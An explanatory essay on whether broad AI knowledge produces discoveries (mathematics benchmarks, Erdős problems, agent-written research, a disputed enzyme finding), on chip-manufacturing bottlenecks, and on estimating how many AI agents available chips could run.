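The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) to test breadth and depth together. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. GPT-4o scored about 3% when the exam appeared. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November, and later models have scored higher.

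Scores started low partly because the organizers kept only questions that leading models had failed. FutureHouse, a research organization, also found published evidence against about 29% of the official chemistry and biology answers it checked. A question about hummingbird tendons may test memory more than a biologist's judgement.

FrontierMath Tier 4 depends less on memory. Its problems are research-level mathematics, and a program can check each answer. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Fourteen months later, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. By then Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and had published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, a model that solved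 all the others would have scored 58%.

A near-perfect score on these problems is strong evidence of deep skill in solving difficult mathematics. It doesn't measure the ability to find a good question and establish that it has an answer, which is also part of a mathematician's work, because someone had already done this for each problem.

### Problems nobody had solved

Thomas Bloom runs a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He selected 68 for Epoch AI that were still unsolved as of August 2026, choosing those that seemed most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

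Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two and the other four solved none. In further runs with more money and varied setups, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
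| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt, but it also made 172 attempts at problems it never solved. More money and attempts clearly helped, but not with most of the problems.

The test also understates how well a model can find proofs, because writing them in Lean can be a large project in itself. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's standard library didn't yet include.

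That same month, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that an internal version of Astra had produced new results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio disagreed about one of them, because two recent papers by people had already brought the solution closer. Even so, few mathematicians could contribute to such a wide range of fields, so these results are better evidence than any exam that one model can have both breadth and depth.

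### Checking 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. That proof would be deep work if it is correct.

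Most of the results still need checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. A Lean proof makes a logical error very unlikely, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

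The release doesn't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures as well. Bloom's 68 problems partly make up for this, because he chose them before the release. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's release. Astra had solved five by the start of September, so the total more than tripled in two months, although OpenAI used a different model and didn't work under Epoch's budget.

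The manuscripts also vary in how useful they are to other mathematicians. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. A specialist is normally expected to explain a result well enough for others to build on it, and a correct Lean proof doesn't do that.

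Several mathematicians suspect that the model proposed some of its own problems, because some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has some of the judgement that exams can't test, but we would need to see the proposed questions that OpenAI discarded to know how much.

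### Research without an automatic checker

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of judgement more directly. They took the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It couldn't look up the findings because the papers weren't public. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

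The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality was among the better marks, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents had proposed directions much like the original authors' but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent less than half of their model budgets.

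The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised. An experienced researcher might have responded by designing a better experiment, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They had the relevant criticism and plenty of money left, so missing facts can't explain the failure.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software for coding agents produced much the same problems. Neither test included Astra or the model behind the October manuscripts, so stronger models may do better. The mathematical results don't show whether they would, because mathematicians can often state in advance what would count as a solution, while deciding that is a large part of the work in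 much of AI research.

### Connecting fields

A model that knows a thousand fields moderately well might discover things that no specialist would. The standard example comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 he noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, while others linked high viscosity and clumping to Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow too much in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

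He reasoned that if one literature connects A with B and another connects B with C, A may affect C. The number of pairs to check grows quickly with the number of specialities, and 1,000 specialities form 1,000 × 999 / 2, or 499,500, pairs. Someone who knows three specialities covers three pairs, while a model with knowledge of all 1,000 could in principle examine every pair.

In 2023 Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorized so much had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would have noticed some cures. Amodei replied that the models knew a great deal but weren't yet skilled enough to put it together. When Patel raised the question again in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander answered that people also miss most connections between facts they know, unless something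 brings both facts to mind at once.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern suggested a way for models to find new connections between things they already know. People's minds wander, but models think only when prompted. A developer could have a model repeatedly take two random pieces of knowledge and look for a link, then use a second model to keep only the promising ideas. Most of the computation would produce nothing useful, but a few good ideas might justify the expense.

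The difficult part would be the second model's task of separating real links from false ones. Suppose the first model proposes 100,000 links, of which 100 are real. If the second recognizes 90% of the real links and rejects 95% of the false ones, it keeps 90 real links and 4,995 false ones. A laboratory would have to test about 56 suggestions for each one that worked. Improving that ratio takes the judgement of someone who knows which results in each field to trust, so finding connections between fields depends on expertise in those fields as well as broad knowledge.

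So far, breadth has been most useful for finding existing work. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the solutions were already in published papers that Bloom hadn't seen. The announcement was an embarrassing mistake, but finding the papers was useful, since relevant papers are often scattered and use different terms for the same thing. Swanson's discovery also began with published papers that the right people hadn't read, although he had to combine them to get something new.

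### The disputed enzyme

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) made a better-known claim of discovery. It said that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA sequences for interesting versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for an odd version of the enzyme was next to short repeated sequences. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

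Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN days later that his unpublished research contained "essentially the same finding". He says his team identified the sequences in 2022, and that he had used Claude extensively, giving it access to his thesis and shared laboratory files. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he acknowledges he has no proof that Claude drew on this material. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered the agents towards them.

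If Claude found the sequences independently, it matched a specialist's discovery in less than a day. That would be impressive, but it would be weak evidence that breadth leads to discoveries. The agents searched a huge amount of data within one field, and any biologist who studies these enzymes would know about CRISPR. Swanson's link was different because it connected findings from two groups of researchers who weren't reading each other's work.

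### When is breadth enough?

Breadth can replace depth when a question needs modest knowledge of several fields. A small company's contract might involve tax, employment law and data protection. Three specialists would each know their own part better, but hiring all three might cost more than the contract is worth. A general model competent in all three could be the best adviser the company can afford, as long as someone notices when the question is harder than it looks.

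A model can also partly make up for a lack of depth when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Suppose it has a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 50 attempts it has a 64% chance of at least one success, and Lean can identify any correct proof. Without Lean, a mathematician might have to read 50 convincing arguments to find it. This works only if the model has some chance of success on each attempt, and on most of Bloom's problems Astra may have had almost none.

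Breadth helps much less when few people can judge the work or the results take years. An AI company can hire 300 cancer specialists this month to grade a model's research plans, and the model will probably learn to write plans they like. But nobody will know which plans were good until the trials finish.

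## Could chip manufacturing limit how capable AI becomes?

Larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all need AI chips, and very few companies can make them. In an AI chip, a logic die does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it holds the model's parameters so that the die can read them quickly. Manufacturers make both from thin discs of silicon called wafers. Advanced packaging then joins the die and the memory into one chip.

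### From lithography machine to data centre

Chip production depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for an average of about $270 million each. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026.

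In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would add 30% to its capacity for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October it expected demand to exceed that expanded capacity. It has started building a large new site in Eindhoven, but CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase won't be finished until 2029. Until then, ASML can upgrade machines its customers already own and sell faster new ones. A model due in early 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one.

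The world's total printing capacity grows more slowly than ASML's annual output because chipmakers keep their machines for many years. If they already had 300 EUV machines, a hypothetical number, adding 65 would raise the total by 22%, even though ASML's output had risen by 48%. Makers of logic and memory chips also compete for these machines.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most new AI chips use its 3 nm process (a label for a generation of technology, not a measurement). Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue that the company's output of 3 nm wafers rose 64% during 2025, from 244,000 in the first quarter to 400,000 in the fourth.

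Much of that growth was a one-off. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says TSMC was using only about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025 and nearly all of it by the end of the year. Going from 70% to 100% raises output by 43% without any new equipment. TSMC has since pushed some machines beyond their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance, and is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. It needs new factories, called fabs, to produce much more.

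TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, SemiWiki reports. A fab that TSMC approved at the end of 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. According to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, the company's capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 was $40.6 billion, about as much as in all of 2025. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) lists some earlier projects that will add output sooner, with new 3 nm production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

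Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They make it by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. The HBM market roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, partly because of a shift to more expensive types. The companies can convert DRAM production to HBM, but they lose much more ordinary memory than they gain in HBM. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that HBM takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the newest version will take nearly four times as many.

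Each new AI chip also tends to carry more HBM. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, so Nvidia would need 50% more HBM to make as many Rubins as it made Blackwells.

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging with a process called CoWoS, which puts the logic die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. Capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and Epoch's sources expect roughly 100,000 by the end of 2026. Packaging is also easier to move to other companies than the other steps are. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some chips, and Google and Amazon are adopting an alternative from Intel.

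Finished chips still need a data centre and electricity. Developers can often build a data centre faster than TSMC can build a fab, but a new power plant or a large grid connection may take many years. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern. Power supply may be catching up, though. On an October 2026 call, SK Hynix told investors that big cloud companies had secured more than twice as much power capacity as a year earlier, according to a Chinese report on the call, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026).

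### The scarcest step keeps moving

A chip is useless without any one of these things, so the scarcest one limits how much computing power companies can add. When companies invest to relieve one shortage, another step becomes the limit:

| Period | Scarcest step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | CNAS |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging, among the parts of a chip | Epoch AI |
| 2024 and 2025 | Power, across the whole build-out | CNAS |
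| 2026 | 3 nm logic wafers, with memory next | Chiam and colleagues |

The second and third rows overlap because packaging could limit how many chips Nvidia made at the same time as a cloud company had more chips on order than it could power. The steps also affect one another. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. TSMC also has little reason to add packaging lines if it won't have enough wafers to package.

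Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity (CoWoS) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on chip production that year. The 90% share is weak evidence by itself, because CoWoS and HBM exist mainly for AI chips, and AI companies would buy most of both even if supply were plentiful. The 12% share is more informative, because phone and computer makers were using most of the advanced wafers, and AI companies could get more by outbidding them, without waiting for new fabs.

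The number of wafers AI companies use can't grow faster than total output for long. Suppose they want twice as many wafers each year while total output grows by 30%. Their share would rise from 12% to 18%, 28%, 44% and 67%, and in the fifth year they would want more than the total output. From then on, their supply could grow only as fast as the total.

AI companies are already close to running out of 3 nm wafers they can take from phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are much higher than Epoch's 12%, partly because they exclude the older 5 nm process and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. Going from 60% to 86% would give AI companies 43% more wafers even if total output stayed the same. After that, taking every remaining wafer would give them only 16% more.

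Memory is in a similar position. According to CNAS, AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, so its share can't double again. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free enough memory to equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But that figure compares bits, and HBM takes about three times as many wafers per bit, so the freed wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand.

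In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 340,000 times Chinchilla's training compute, would probably be feasible by then. It expected power and chips to be tighter limits than data or the delays in coordinating so many chips. Within chip production, it emphasized the limits on packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

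This list of bottlenecks has held up fairly well so far. Power and chips have been the main constraints, and packaging and HBM were the tightest parts of chip production in 2025. But the shortage of logic wafers in 2026 shows that such a list can quickly go out of date. The forecast for 2030 is harder to judge because it estimated what would be feasible, and developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

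### Why didn't chipmakers build more?

The shortage can't end quickly because fabs take years to build, but construction times don't explain why it began. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a fab started then could have been producing chips by 2026. Instead, TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022.

Chipmakers had reasons to be careful about expanding. During the 2021 chip shortage, customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers to be sure of getting enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet this apparent demand and then had too much capacity. Memory makers have been through many such cycles, and CNAS says the number of significant producers has fallen from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether demand for AI will last, because a mistake would be a disaster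 for the company.

Demand for chips could still fall. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), market analyst Zavier Wong says that slower development of new AI models would quickly affect chipmakers. Several leaders of AI companies have called for such a slowdown.

The same history is a reason to be cautious about chipmakers' forecasts. SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, and told investors that customers want more than twice what it can deliver. Some customers may again be asking for more than they need. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out that memory makers also want to reassure investors that AI isn't a bubble. However, SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers that cover more than half of its output in 2027 and 2028.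 These agreements usually run for five years and include deposits, which make customers less likely to order twice.

TSMC's outlook has become less certain. In April 2026, Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. By October, he said the gap was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Yicai).

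### How fast could computing power grow?

CNAS estimates that AI computing power from new chips has recently grown more than threefold a year. This growth comes from the industry making more wafers, AI companies taking a larger share of them, and each new generation of chips doing more work per wafer. Of these, only wafer production and the work done per wafer can keep increasing indefinitely.

Suppose that AI companies already had every advanced wafer, that wafer output grew by 30% a year, and that the chips from each wafer could do 50% more computation every year. Computing power from new chips would then roughly double each year (1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95). These numbers are invented, and 30% may be too low while TSMC is expanding so fast. Wei expects output from TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, to double in 2027. SK Hynix expects the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by 40% a year until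 2030, which would give about the same doubling as the example if each dollar also bought 40% more computation every year.

Designers can also use less of a scarce part in each chip, so a shortage limits chip production less than the supply figures suggest. SK Hynix says that some customers are switching from 12 layers of memory in each HBM stack to 8 so that they can build more chips from a limited supply, though each chip may then be less useful for running a large model.

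If chip production grew more slowly, growth in the total number of chips in use wouldn't slow immediately, because companies keep using older chips. If factories made 10 million chips a year and each lasted six years, the total would keep growing until it reached 60 million. Shortages also encourage companies to use old equipment for longer. Meta plans to keep some of its older data centres running because it can't get new servers fast enough, and CNAS found that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago.

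### Slower growth is not a ceiling

Better training methods let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Researchers therefore talk about effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If physical compute grows by a factor of h each year and methods improve by a factor of m, the time needed for a hundredfold gain in effective compute is:

years = ln 100 / ln(h × m)

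The growth rates in this table are illustrative, not forecasts:

| Growth in hardware per year | Improvement in methods per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 1.7 |
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 2.1 |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 2.6 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 3.1 |
| None | 3× | 3× | 4.2 |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× | 5.7 |

Suppose a model with 100 times today's effective compute could do all of a chemist's research. If hardware grew fivefold each year, that model would arrive in 1.7 years. If hardware grew only 1.5 times a year, it would take 3.1 years. The slower growth would delay the model by about 17 months but wouldn't make it less capable. Even if the supply of computing power stopped growing, better methods alone would produce the model in a little over four years, as long as they kept improving at the same rate.

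A ceiling would be a level of ability that AI could not pass, however much effective compute grew. If the chemist's judgement about which experiments to try could come only from years of results that nobody had collected, a developer might reach the hundredfold gain and still not have a model with that judgement. More chips would help only by making it cheaper to collect or simulate those results.

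Slower hardware growth could also slow the improvement in methods, as in the last row of the table, because better methods may take a lot of computing power to find. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. CNAS says that companies short of computing power have to choose among limiting customers' use, raising prices, training smaller models and cutting research. If the annual improvement in methods fell from threefold to 1.5 times, the hundredfold gain would take 5.7 years instead of 3.1.

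Forecasts of rapid AI progress depend heavily on how closely research progress is tied to the supply of chips. Someone who thinks that good ideas are scarce and that experiments need little compute will expect automated researchers to make up for slow chip production. But if large experiments are essential, additional AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

Effective compute is also only an input to a model's capability. The scaling law for pretraining has diminishing returns, so a hundredfold gain in effective compute doesn't make a model a hundred times better at anything. A single multiplier also can't represent a new method that lets models do something they couldn't do before at any scale.

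### Could AI speed up chip-making?

If very capable AI could quickly produce more chips, those chips could run and train more AI, and manufacturing limits might not last. The counterargument is that AI may soon do all of the industry's desk work ten times as fast as people, but most of the delay is elsewhere.

EUV machines are one source of delay. ASML takes months to assemble and test each one, and its specialized suppliers of precise parts would have to expand their own factories before it could build more. Construction also takes time, since concrete needs weeks to harden fully even when the work is well planned.

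Testing is even harder to speed up. A wafer takes months to go through thousands of steps, and a small change in an early step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Engineers can't simulate all these interactions, so they have to make real wafers, look for faults, adjust the process and try again. AI could find the cause of a fault in minutes, but it would still have to wait months for the next wafers. Robots wouldn't help much either, because advanced fabs have already automated most of the routine work.

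A rough calculation shows how much such delays matter. Suppose a new fab takes 4.5 years to reach full output, and 1.5 of those years are spent waiting for people to design, plan or analyse something. If AI did that work ten times as fast, the total would fall to 3.15 years, a saving of 30%. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below three years. The 1.5-year figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the wait were only half a year, the saving would be 10%.

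One reply is that AI could raise the supply of computing power without new fabs. For example, if 60% of the chips on a wafer work and AI raises that to 80%, the same fab produces a third more working chips. AI could also design chips that get more computing power from each wafer, or write software that makes better use of chips already in data centres. Software can spread in days, whereas a new chip design takes months to produce. All of these gains have limits, but they could arrive before the first new fabs are finished.

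Another reply is that construction time delays each fab but doesn't limit how many companies can build at once. TSMC plans 13 new factories in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. If AI became valuable enough, customers could pay for many more in advance, which would reduce chipmakers' risk if demand fell. Much of the 2026 shortage came from low investment in earlier years, which money and confidence could have prevented. Elon Musk is already planning his own fabs through a project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing a partnership with it.

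But new fabs would still need lithography machines, and ASML can't fill the orders it already expects for 2027 and 2028. So this reply is weak over the next two or three years. It is much stronger over ten, because ASML's suppliers could expand several times over in that time, and robots might build factories and make parts for more robots. The need for machines and concrete is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump in chip production, but a much weaker guide to how fast production could grow once an economy had reorganized itself around making chips.

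### The energy in each operation

Physics limits how energy-efficient ordinary computing can become. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 uses about 700 watts to do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

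The room for improvement is much smaller, because a single operation erases many bits. If it erases 10,000, the chip uses only about 24,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase them. Transistors also need far more than the minimum to work reliably and to send signals along wires, so today's kind of chip will probably stop becoming more efficient well before the limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, but nobody has built a practical reversible AI chip.

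Developers will have to find enough electricity to run their chips long before that limit matters. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power enough H100s to do at most 4.5 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. Finishing the training run that Epoch thought feasible by 2030 in a year would take more than four times as much power, even if every chip ran at full speed and cooling used no power. Chips that were ten times as efficient could do the same run in a year with less than half a gigawatt.

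## How many AI agents could the available chips run?

An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The chips that train a model can also run it, and a developer can start as many agents from one trained model as its chips will support. Even a model no better than a competent employee could have large effects if a company could run ten million copies of it.

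### Counting operations

Running a model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter (in a mixture-of-experts model, only those it uses for that token). That gives the number of operations one agent needs each second, and dividing the chips' combined speed by it gives the number of agents:

agents ≈ (chips × operations per second × utilisation) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)

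Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Take a company with a million chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, at 10% utilisation. Its model has 200 billion active parameters, and each agent writes 50 tokens a second:

(10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.1) / (2 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 50) = 10²⁰ / (2 × 10¹³) = 5 million

That is five agents per chip.

A similar calculation shows how many copies of a model could run on the chips that trained it. Pretraining takes 6ND operations, so if it lasts T seconds, the chips do 6ND/T operations a second. A copy that writes s tokens a second needs 2Ns. At the same utilisation, the number of copies is therefore:

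copies ≈ (6ND / T) / (2Ns) = 3D / (T × s)

The number of parameters, N, cancels out. A model ten times larger needs ten times as many chips to train in the same time on the same text, and those chips can run about as many copies of it as the original chips could run of the smaller model. With 15 trillion training tokens, 100 days of training and agents that each write 10 words (about 13 tokens) a second, the chips could run roughly 400,000 agents. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes an earlier estimate of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at the same speed. It also quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that the resources used to train a future model could run "millions of instances of it". Reaching millions would take several times as much training text, or a lot of reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, since both require more chips.

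### Why memory often runs out first

Utilisation is low largely because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. For every new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from HBM. It can use one reading to produce the next token for hundreds of agents at once, so the reading time per agent is small. But it also has to read each agent's context (the text the agent is working with) separately, because agents on different tasks have different contexts.

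A context takes up far more memory than the text itself, because the model saves intermediate results for every token. These saved results, called the KV cache, spare it from processing the whole text again at each step. eli5defi's *The AI Memory Wall* calculates the cache's size for a mid-size model with 32 layers, each of which saves two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token, at two bytes a number. That comes to 131 kilobytes per token, so a context of 128,000 tokens takes up about 17 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100.

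To redo the example with memory included, assume that:

- the model has a trillion parameters in total, of which 200 billion are active, and each takes one byte
- the company divides its chips into groups of 64, and each group holds one copy of the model
- each chip has an H100's memory, which it can read at 3,350 gigabytes a second
- each token of context takes 100 kilobytes, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes 10 gigabytes.

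A group has 5,120 gigabytes of memory. The parameters take up 1,000, which leaves room for 412 contexts. The speed of reading memory is a slightly tighter limit. The group can read 214,400 gigabytes a second, and reading the parameters 50 times a second uses 50,000 of that. It has to read nearly all of them each time because, with hundreds of agents running, almost every expert is needed by at least one agent. Reading each agent's context 50 times a second uses another 500, so the group can serve about 329 agents. The company has 15,625 groups, so it could run about 5.1 million agents.

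| Context per agent | Agents that fit in memory | Agents that memory is fast enough to serve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 64 million | 51 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 6.4 million | 5.1 million |
| 250,000 tokens | 2.6 million | 2.1 million |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 640,000 | 510,000 |

At full utilisation, the first formula would give 50 million agents, so its 10% utilisation amounts to assuming a context of about 100,000 tokens. With a million tokens, utilisation would fall to about 1%. The real numbers of agents would be lower than those in the table, because memory rarely runs at its top speed and long contexts also need extra computation.

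Doubling the model's total and active parameters would reduce the 5.1 million agents to 3.6 million, if its contexts took no more memory. Doubling each agent's speed instead would reduce them to 1.8 million, because the chips would have to read all the parameters twice as often. Halving the speed would raise the number only to 6.4 million, because the memory would have no room for more, though it would be fast enough for nearly 12 million. Linking more chips lets more agents share each reading of the parameters, if the chips can exchange data quickly enough. Nvidia's GB300 system links 72 chips, and Nvidia partly credits this design for the system's performance with agents.

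Estimates of how much context agents use vary widely. Nvidia's post describes AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Its requests average about 27,000 tokens, which would allow 19 million agents in the example. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a rival benchmark with contexts of up to a million tokens. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, come from prompts already in the cache. Reusing cached tokens saves a lot of computation, but they still take up memory.

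Memory also helps explain why the capacity to run agents has grown faster than the chips' raw speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li compares the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. The estimate assumes contexts of 262,000 tokens, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. With contexts that long, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip. But when Epoch AI checked its model of chip performance against Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. Counts of agents based on chip specifications could easily be too high by the same factor of about two.

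### What do published estimates count?

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers". They thought OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. From the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT, they estimated about 20 trillion tokens a day. They combined the two estimates to get a median of 19 trillion.

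Converting tokens into workers was harder. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, that is about 240,000 tokens a day, and OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which would reduce the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. The final 90% interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million, so the estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more. Denain and colleagues applied the estimate only to tasks that models could already do.

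A digital worker here does eight hours of human work per day, while the formula above counts agents running at once. At 50 tokens a second, 19 trillion tokens a day would keep 4.4 million agents running around the clock. The formula gives 2.4 million for 480,000 chips, which is reasonable agreement for such rough methods.

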